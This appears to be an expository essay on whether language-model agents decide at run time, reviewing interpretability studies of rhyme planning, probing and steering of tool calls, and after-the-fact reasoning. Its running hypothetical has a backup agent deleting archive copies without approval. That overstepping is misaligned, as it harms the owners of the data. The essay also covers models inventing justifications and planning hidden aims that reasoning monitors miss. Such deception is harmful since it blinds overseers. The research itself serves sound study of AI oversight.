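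The defender of training argued that a powerful agent is worrying because training has selected its outputs for their results, so it will choose different outputs if people try to prevent those results. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, gives the answer that best meets a standard such as truth, whatever people plan to do with it. On this account, the risk is greatest for a system trained on distant outcomes through constant contact with the world, such as one rewarded for a company's share price over several years. Current reinforcement learning of language models is much less risky, and training that scores outputs without regard to their consequences is the least risky.

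Critics answered with a chess program that only grades moves by quality. If somebody always plays the move with the best grade, the program wins games, even though its weights haven't changed and it has only classified moves. They also doubted that people can easily avoid building agents, since an obvious use of an oracle is to ask it for a robot's code and run that code. *The Cartesian Cut* doesn't settle the argument, because it says only that the boundary can exist around a model with any kind of training.

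The kind of training may also matter less to whether a system is an agent than it seems. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* argues that researchers adopted the word "agent" for systems trained by reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to how those systems work inside. Its author had long assumed that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents and other training doesn't, but came to think the terminology had encouraged this assumption. Finding out whether a network plans internally requires examining the network.

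The backup case helps to separate the two claims. In a hypothetical version, an oracle gives only true answers, and a wrapper asks it which command is most likely to make the backup succeed, then runs that command. If the configuration file is locked, the next question includes the error message, and the true answer may now be to delete old copies directly. The combination gets around the obstacle, so it has agency in the sense that matters for safety, even though the oracle never chose an answer for its effects. But the office can redirect it by changing the question, though that might not work if the aim came from training. How a model is used therefore affects whether its abilities steer anything, while its training affects how much of that steering people can undo by using it differently.

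### Whether agency in the wrapper is easier to inspect

People can read code and stored text more easily than weights. The essay *On the future of language models* compares scaffolding to a good management structure and fine-tuning (further training) to learning on the job. It argues that agents look much safer when their agency comes from scaffolding rather than fine-tuning, because developers can make scaffolded agents transparent by design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people or weaker AI systems could check each written plan before it takes effect.

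Readable text doesn't always mean what it appears to mean. A critic of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagined a wrapper that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before use, so that the stored text "do not write a poem" makes the system write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that someone who knows the architecture can still work out what the stored text does. That is true when the rule is in the code, but a model could also learn its own way of using stored notes, which the wrapper's code would not reveal. *The Cartesian Cut* adds that a model's written reasons can be rationalisations that had little to do with its output.

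Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether a very advanced model might use a language agent to promote its own goals. They thought this would be difficult, partly because the model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent. This assumption is out of date, since prompts now list the available tools and developers train models to use them. A better reason they gave is that the weights don't change during use, so a plan that lasts from one run to the next would have to be in the stored memory, where people could look for it.

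The wrapper's code may not be available either. Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its source code, and excluded several other commercial products for similar reasons. Customers and outside researchers mostly can't inspect these wrappers, though their developers can. A reader of *On the future of language models* wanted people to forbid using machine learning to optimise scaffolding, because it could turn readable code into another black box. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* already lists automated optimisation of wrappers among the ways to raise a fixed model's score.

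Inspecting the wrapper is still worthwhile, because many dangerous permissions are visible there. Anyone who read the backup wrapper's code before the first run could have seen that it would carry out a deletion without approval, though not that the model would choose to shorten the archive.

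## Does the model weigh alternative continuations as it runs?

The backup model was responding to a new log, with that night's times and file sizes, when it wrote 14 in place of 30. Neither the weights nor the wrapper contained a stored reply to that log. This supports the argument that models make decisions at run time, because each run is a new computation over a new context and nothing settles the output until that computation takes place.

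A language model can work out an answer at least partly through intermediate steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model activated a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer.

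Computing an answer afresh in a new context is weak evidence that a model chose anything. A pocket calculator works out each total when somebody presses the equals key, including totals it has never produced before, and nobody thinks it considered any other total. A fresh computation can even consist largely of looking things up. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the sum and separately finds its last digit using what Lindsey and colleagues call "lookup table" features. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept.) These features respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5. One of them was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the sum was 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the model was applying a memorised table in a new context.

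### Three tests for a run-time decision

To show that a model made a run-time decision, an experiment has to establish three things:

1. Before the output, the model represents at least two possible continuations.
2. It compares them by where they lead.
3. The comparison causes the output.

The calculator fails the first test. A chess program that searches through moves passes all three, because it lists the legal moves, works out the positions they lead to, scores those positions and plays the move with the best score. Changing a score in its memory can change the move it plays.

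Language models are harder to judge. Every forward pass ends with a score for each token in the vocabulary, so in a weak sense a model always has alternatives. But the first test requires the alternatives to be continuations, such as a tool call or the end of a sentence, and a token's score needn't depend on what would come after it.

The second test is the most demanding because a habitual choice can look like the result of comparing options. Even if the backup model represented both shortening the archive and asking the administrator, it might have selected the first by association alone, regardless of the results of either option.

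Researchers could check this by changing what one option leads to, for example by editing the log so that the old copies are tiny and deleting sixteen of them would free almost no space. The model would fail the test if it shortened the archive anyway. Switching to another repair wouldn't prove that it had compared the results, because it might instead have learned a habit that takes file sizes into account. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find an option's expected result in the model's activations, alter it, and see whether the output changed.

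### What the sampler settles

The sampler can't pass the second test, but it does affect which continuation appears. How much it matters depends on the probabilities it receives. Suppose the backup model reaches a point where it can either call the tool that changes the setting or write to the employee, and that a single token settles which. The network gives the tool call a probability of 0.98 and the message 0.02. With only two options, softmax reduces to

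p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / τ))

where Δ is the gap between the two scores, which programmers call logits, and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = ln 49, or about 3.9. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap, which squares the odds. They go from 49 to 1 to 2,401 to 1, and the probability of the tool call rises to about 0.9996.

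The sampler has little effect on the outcome here. Over a year of nightly runs, it would pick the message about seven times at a temperature of 1, and about once in 2,400 runs at half that temperature. If the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.48 instead, the logit gap would be only 0.08, and halving the temperature would raise the leading option to just 0.54. The random draw would then largely determine what happened to the archive on any given night. As Keshet argues, sampling is not choosing, but in the first case the network had done nearly all of the selecting before the sampler ran.

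The probabilities don't show how the network computed them. A model can give "Paris" a very high probability after "The capital of France is" without weighing Paris against Lyon. Two nearly equal probabilities can come from uncertainty about which text usually follows, without any comparison of which would turn out better. Testing whether a model weighs alternatives requires experiments on the network's internal activity, and most of these have used poetry.

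### Candidate words in a rhyming couplet

Rhyme is a convenient test because the last word of a line must meet a requirement set many tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model took the most probable token at every step, with no random sampling, and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

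To see what it did instead, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace some of the original parts. They traced which features in the copy promoted which others, then tested their hypotheses by suppressing or activating features in the original model. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

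Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit". Suppressing the features for both words and activating one for "green" made "green" a likely ending. These interventions worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words in the line. They promoted "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". The researchers inserted a word in each of 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "rabbit" inserted, the next line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

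The carrot couplet passes the first test, since two candidates were active at once. The interventions also show that a candidate's representation can cause both the final word and the words leading up to it, which is much of what the third test requires. But the couplet may not pass the second test. Rabbits and carrots often appear together in text, so "rabbit" may simply have had the stronger association. Writing towards "rabbit" shows that the target shaped the line, but it doesn't show that the model compared a line ending in "rabbit" with a line ending in "habit" and preferred one.

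It is also unclear how often the model plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the method missed the features. The 70% figure measures how well an inserted plan works, not how often the model forms one unaided. More generally, the researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

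### Why decoding a future word does not show planning

Several earlier studies trained probes to predict a model's later words from its present activations, and some called the result planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that successful prediction isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't plan, yet its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead. A probe can also pick up information that the model contains but never uses.

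Under one definition, planning without written reasoning must meet two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce it later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the representation also helped to produce the word "is", which is unlikely because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

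A probe can sometimes predict a model's later output from activations that have little effect on that output. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well, with scores of about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The information might also have been present at other tokens. But the words before the animal showed no sign of preparation for it either. For example, one sentence described a "small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many animals.

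Their clearest evidence of planning comes from a much smaller problem, choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to say "accountant" and "a" if it is going to say "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), wrote "an" more than 80% of the time when the answer required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five greatly improved the answers of the models that had failed, including the middle-sized ones.

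Small models could compute the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb. In a similar task about animals leaving, they computed that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, but it involves only one planned word and one word of preparation. It isn't a decision by the three tests, because the description of the job had already determined the profession and the model only had to make the article agree with it.

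### Where the studies of rhyme disagree

Whether other models plan rhymes as Haiku does depends partly on where researchers look. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 open models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in many of them, and the signal grew stronger in larger models. The researchers then tested whether the models used it. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", copied the activations at one position from the second run into the first, and counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear". Across five such pairs of lines, copying every layer at once gave these results for four of the models:

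| Model | Redirected by copying the last word of line one | Redirected by copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 and peaked at 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position to another. The other models also contained the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there. They could get the sound from "fright" at any point in the line, so they did not have to settle on a rhyme before starting it.

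Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe implicit planning (planning in activations rather than in written text) as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and used the difference to steer the model. In the 23 models they tested, steering at the last word of the first line usually made the second line follow the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. After a line ending in "wing", one model would normally write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

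The measurements mostly agree. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. The papers differ mainly on what counts as planning. Steering at the last word of the first line may change how the model represents that line's sound. This would change the rhyme even if the model didn't select a rhyming word until it reached the end of the second line.

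Maar and colleagues found better evidence in the words before the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, hid the first line, and asked the model for an ending. If a model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead up to "trick", it should return to that rhyme more often than chance, even with only those words to go on. All the models did. In a question-answering task, steering the models towards a different answer also shifted their choice of "a" or "an" before it, which fits the "accountant" result.

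Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in couplets. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme worked in up to about 40% of cases. But when the researchers kept steering and had the models write only the last word, the new rhyme was as likely after the original line as after the line written under steering, so the steered line had apparently done little to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues hid the first line in their test, which may have made slight preparation easier to detect. Both results are compatible with models writing lines that favour a rhyme without preparing for a particular word.

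A model can complete even the carrot couplet by improvising the rhyme instead of planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as planning for a future word only if it promotes that word and suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between and removes the word from the output. No feature in the poem met these criteria. Features for "habit" began to affect the output only at the final step, where cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined.

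The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. As the model wrote the word "digits", features for "sort" were already active, and its program then sorted the digits. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed those features, the model began with "max_num =" instead and produced a program that failed the tests. This second program appeared only after the intervention, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had represented it beforehand or chosen between the two. Across the tasks, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

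Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in two small open models. As in Haiku, inserting a rhyme word worked at only one position, but in these models that position was the last token before the rhyme. In one prompt, the insertion raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%. A correction from July 2026 adds that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in these models. Jacopin also tried to reverse the model's choice by inserting a contradictory word in later layers, at up to twice the original strength, but the choice didn't change. On this evidence, the small models select a word early in a forward pass and the later layers don't revise it. Jacopin notes that this may be a general property of such networks, whose later layers tend to refine what earlier ones produce.

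Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters relied on the line break and a Llama model with 70 billion showed no sign of doing so. Training may matter more. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, which they expect to increase the pressure. If they are right, small open models are a poor guide to how much the leading agents of 2026 plan.

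The rhyme experiments also have a limit that better methods wouldn't remove. In most of them, the model represented a sound that the first line required. A model can represent "-ight" at the line break without representing two candidate words that end in it. Only the Haiku study reports competing words.

### Correct paths that the model did not take

A model might also keep track of a good continuation that it doesn't use. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for this in small networks they trained to find paths through graphs. The input was a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, and the network had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Each graph contained two correct paths and an incorrect "decoy", with no intermediate points in common.

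The researchers compressed the network's activations before its first output into a small set of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the two are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Using only graphs that the network had solved, the researchers tested whether its activations carried more information about the correct path it had not used than about the decoy.

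For paths of four points, networks with ordinary next-token training had 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path. For paths of six points, the ratio was 1.45. The networks also solved fewer of the longer problems, 60% compared with 92% of the short ones. Training networks to predict several tokens at once gave ratios of 6.3 for four points and 1.8 for six.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to meeting the second test. A path is correct if it reaches the goal, so the activations apparently distinguished continuations by where they led. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't alter the information about the unused path, so they can't say whether it affected the output. Both correct paths also reached the goal in the same number of steps, so the task gave the network no basis for choosing between them. A fuller test would give one path a disadvantage, check that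 the activations represent it, then change that representation and see whether the network switches paths.

The same study measured how far ahead the network's early activations carried information about its later predictions. When the task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In path-finding it remained high, and on the short paths the activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would fit a network that works backwards from the goal. The planning horizon therefore depends on the task, at least in small networks trained for one task at a time. A short horizon on text that requires no foresight doesn't show that a network can't look ahead when a task demands it.

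No single experiment shows a model passing all three tests. Haiku represented two candidate words, and those representations affected the line it wrote, but there is no evidence that it compared outcomes. The path-finding networks distinguished good continuations from bad ones, but there is no evidence that this determined their choice. The design of the networks doesn't seem to rule out passing, since Ma and Rui cite earlier evidence that a chess-playing neural network learned to look ahead. It is still an open question whether current language models weigh options inside a forward pass.

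### Comparing options in writing

A model can spread a comparison over several passes. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and each token passes through them once, however hard the question is. Maar and colleagues mention a sceptical argument that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be reasoning in a principled way. They reply that it could still plan using simpler rules of thumb, as people do when they speak. Written reasoning avoids much of the problem, because a 300-token passage takes 300 passes, and each pass can use the text produced by earlier ones.

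The backup model could write that shortening the archive would lose sixteen copies, that moving old copies to another disk would need a disk it can't find, and that asking the administrator would leave the backup failing until morning. By the time it produced a tool call, all three options and their expected results would be part of its input, so no single pass would have had to hold them all in its activations from the start. A search wrapper, like the one in Moatless Tools, can also do some of the comparing.

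When such text passes the first two tests, people can read it, which is an advantage for safety. Hanna and Ameisen warn that strong planning inside the activations could let a model pursue a hidden aim without alerting people who monitor its reasoning. They saw little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, though it increased with model size.

Writing out the reasoning also gives the sampler more influence. Suppose the reasoning could take a different turn at ten points, and the most probable token at each has a probability of 0.9. The chance that the sampler picks the most probable token all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The final tool call may then have a probability of 0.98 given the reasoning, even though the reasoning depended on several random draws. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that two runs on the same evidence can form different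 beliefs. The sampler can determine which considerations get written down, but the network still compares them and works out what follows.

The third test remains the difficult one, because a written comparison may not be what caused the output. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, although its internal method was different. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers. The models then often wrote reasoning that justified those answers, so the answer shaped the reasoning.

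Researchers can test whether the consequences a model writes down affect its choice by editing the text. They can change "would lose sixteen copies" to "would lose nothing" and let the model continue. A different tool call would show that the written consequence mattered. If the call stays the same after many such edits, something else probably determined it.

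## Is a tool call decided before or during the written reasoning?

A model may already favour one action before it starts writing out its reasoning. In the backup run, the activations at the end of the log might already have made a tool call likely, and in any reasoning it then wrote, the model would have been explaining a choice it had largely made. Researchers have mostly tested this on a simpler choice, whether to call any tool or reply in text, because it has only two outcomes and the output shows which one occurred.

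### Reading the choice from activations

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call contains several thousand requests with lists of tools. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The other benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can.

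The researchers let each model reason and act as usual, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then took the activations x from one layer at the last token before the reasoning began, and trained a linear probe on them. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(tool call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w so that it assigns high probabilities to requests where the model called a tool. The language model doesn't change. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum, its success suggests that the information is present in a simple form.

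Esakkiraja and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the concordance index that Smolin and Wilder used (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). On requests not used in training, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score dropped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, and was close to 1 at the end. The choice indicated before the reasoning matched the one indicated at its end more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in up to a fifth of cases.

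A probe can also score well by picking up features of the prompt. If none of the listed tools fits the request, a competent model's behavior can be predicted almost entirely from the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the probe with a classifier that receives only features of the prompt, and counting only the probe's improvement over this classifier as evidence about the model's internal state.

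The early signal might also be an assessment of the task, which the model needn't act on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. The probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on six models of up to 70 billion parameters. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a tool was necessary and whether the model called one, and found both signals in the activations.

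### Pushing the model towards the other choice

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector. They averaged the activations before the reasoning over all the requests where the model called a tool (μ₊), did the same for the requests where it didn't (μ₋), and took the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then replaced the activations h at the chosen layer with

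h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from a tool call. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for tool calls and (1, 2) for text replies, the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it once to a typical text reply would give (3, 1), the average for a tool call.

The table gives the share of choices that flipped at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 held-out requests. The strength α was 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was 30 because the activations were much larger.

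| Model | Benchmark | Tool call changed to text | Text changed to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Any large disturbance might make a model behave erratically, so the researchers also tested a vector from an unrelated task with activations of similar size, in which models judged whether statements were true or false. This vector flipped no choices in any model or benchmark. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as its size.

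The researchers added the vector while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. With reasoning switched off, the same vector flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices. If the model's state before reasoning had already fixed its choice, reasoning should not have made it easier to steer. A likely explanation is that a longer reply gave the vector more tokens to act on, so some choices flipped during the reasoning.

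### Reasoning that justifies the induced choice

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. When steered towards a tool call, it again noted that the tool couldn't play music, but concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. In another example, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool was available. When steered away from calling it, the model deliberated at length about whether the city name needed a state after it, then asked the user for more details.

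Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other AI models classify how the steered replies differed from the normal ones. Across both tested models and both benchmarks, the classifiers agreed on 161 cases in which steering had produced a tool call. In 108 of these, the reply invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering a model away from a tool call more often produced long hesitation. Sometimes the reasoning grew much longer, but the model still made the original call.

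*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar behaviour on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers steered a model towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the models listed true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These experiments show that a model can write reasoning to fit a choice that researchers imposed on it. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

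### When a probe picks up the next words

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) gives another reason why a probe might find an answer in the activations. Reasoning that compares several candidates has to name them, and just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. A probe at that point could be detecting the next words rather than a settled choice.

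They tested this on artificial puzzles with several named candidates, using only runs in which Qwen3.5-4B reached the correct answer. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to identify the candidate it was about to name and another to identify its final answer. The first probe had an accuracy of 0.966 and the second 0.221, compared with 0.186 for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240. In the conclusion of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, probing identified the final answer no better than chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it, but with an accuracy of 0.857 one token before.

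Han and colleagues found the reverse order when they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with a different kind of probe. The probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline by 0.628 for the final answer and by only 0.230 for the next option mentioned. The probe could detect the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. Since the model, task, positions and probe all changed, the results don't show which change caused the reversal.

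These results undermine the inference that a model has already decided by the point where a probe can find the answer. For the tool-call study, they matter most at the end of the reasoning, where the model is about to write either a tool call or a reply. A probe that detects upcoming text should score nearly perfectly there. The problem is less serious before the reasoning, because the next words are usually an opening such as "The user is asking", whichever action follows. A score above 0.90 at that point needs another explanation, which could still be the prompt.

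Han and colleagues also don't refute the steering results, because a probe that only detected upcoming words couldn't explain why adding a vector changes what the model does. Their own intervention failed a basic check, changing the answer in none of 400 cases, and they decline to use it against earlier causal findings. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues were still steering the model at the token where a tool call would begin, so the changed decisions show that the steering direction influences the action, but not that the model had chosen before it reasoned. Cox and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their experiment and suggest that steering stop before the final answer. A stricter test would steer only at the last token of the prompt.

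### A choice made at the first word

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened at a single position, but with the model's reasoning switched off. They found that changing one verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", could switch Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to replying in text. From 300 such pairs they computed the average difference in activations at the last token of the prompt. Adding this difference once at layer 24 turned every text reply in a held-out set into a tool call, and subtracting it did the reverse.

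The vector came from coding requests but also worked for sending emails. After the researchers adjusted its length, it flipped all 100 test pairs in both directions, while a random vector of the same length flipped none. In long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools, it prevented 36.7% of tool calls and caused a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have written text. Similar vectors had an effect in all seven models the researchers tested, which ranged from 4 to 24 billion parameters. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can also change which tool a model calls, in 56% to 78% of test pairs across eight models.

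This is stronger evidence that activations before the first output token control the choice. However, with reasoning switched off, that first token is the choice, so no written reasoning comes between the activations and the choice. The experiment doesn't show whether the same activations would still control the choice after several hundred words of reasoning.

It does show that the wrapper can affect the choice through the prompt. The probability of a tool call was 0.85 for neutrally worded coding requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or explore. When Gong and colleagues deleted the part of the prompt that showed how to format a tool call, both probabilities fell almost to zero. When they kept only that part, both were nearly 1. The wrapper's instructions had created a strong tendency to call the tool, and words like "discuss" suppressed it. An office might therefore reduce unrequested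 actions by rewording the prompt, though it would have to test this on its own model.

### Choices that form during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent, and found that the choice mostly wasn't made before the written reasoning began. At that point, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. The probe's score stayed at about that level through three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model that they had trained to answer immediately, the decision was already detectable at the end of the prompt, with a score of 0.997.

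Both high scores come just before the model writes its decision, so the problem that Han and colleagues describe applies here too. The low score before the reasoning is more informative, because the same kind of probe clearly worked elsewhere. But this result isn't universal. In full conversations, rather than the short extracts used for the main result, there was a modest early signal beyond what was evident from the text.

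Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting it off halfway changed many of the decisions the model had made with its full reasoning, but replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length changed more of them, so the content had some influence. Mendi and Bent call this effect modest but reliable.

The type of task probably explains much of the difference between the studies. In Cox and colleagues' work, early probes scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms, a task where written reasoning helped most models little or not at all. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On easy factual questions,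 these models often settled on an answer early and kept writing, but on hard science questions they seemed to use their reasoning. The text changed direction almost only in replies where probes also showed a large shift.

### Stopping the reasoning to ask for an answer

Interrupting a model's reasoning is another way, besides probing, to find out when it settles on an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately, to see what it would have answered at each point, including before any reasoning. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average.

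Choosing a tool was the most stable of the four tasks. Across five models, one of them at two effort settings, the chosen tool never changed in 87% to 99% of cases. For Qwen3-4B, it never changed in 98% of cases, compared with 19% for answers to mathematics problems with numerical answers. But the models had to select exactly one tool from a list, and the choice is often obvious from the request. They couldn't decline to act, and the task included nothing like choosing between deleting old copies and asking the administrator.

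The tokens after the last change may also have been useful. A model that checks an answer and finds it correct will keep it, but the check could have found an error. Nobody can tell in advance which change of answer will be the last.

Later text can also override an early answer. When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning, most models seldom changed their answers. But when they substituted reasoning that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested a driving model that writes its reasoning before it acts. When they gave it incorrect reasoning but kept the images and weights the same, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. So text can cause an action even if the model's own text would usually have agreed with its early inclination.

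Most of this evidence comes from open models with between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, since probing and steering require access to a model's activations. The leading agents of late 2026 have had far more training on long tasks with tools. They might settle routine choices even earlier because they were trained on many similar ones, or rely more on their reasoning because training rewarded the results of that reasoning. Boppana and colleagues' tests of two large models suggest that both can happen in the same model.

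### What early commitment means for agency

A choice that a model makes before writing anything can still be a decision. The three tests for a run-time decision don't require the model to compare its options in writing, so it could in principle compare them in its activations while it reads the log. But an early choice could just as easily be a habit.

None of these experiments shows whether the model compares outcomes before it commits to a tool call or only responds to learned cues. The researchers changed how strongly the activations favoured a tool call, but not what the model expected the call to achieve. Gong and colleagues' result with "write" and "discuss" is consistent with a learned response to certain verbs. Evidence of early commitment therefore doesn't count for or against agency in the model, though it does count against the assumption that a model must write out its reasoning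 before it can settle on an action.

This matters most to people who use the written reasoning to find out why a system acted. Suppose the backup model had written that 14 copies were enough because the office only needed two weeks of history. The employee might then add to the prompt that the office needs a full month. If that reason led to the deletion, the correction should prevent it. If the model chose deletion first and made up the reason afterwards, it might delete the copies again and give a different reason. Rerunning the system on a test archive with the corrected prompt would be better evidence than asking the model to explain itself.

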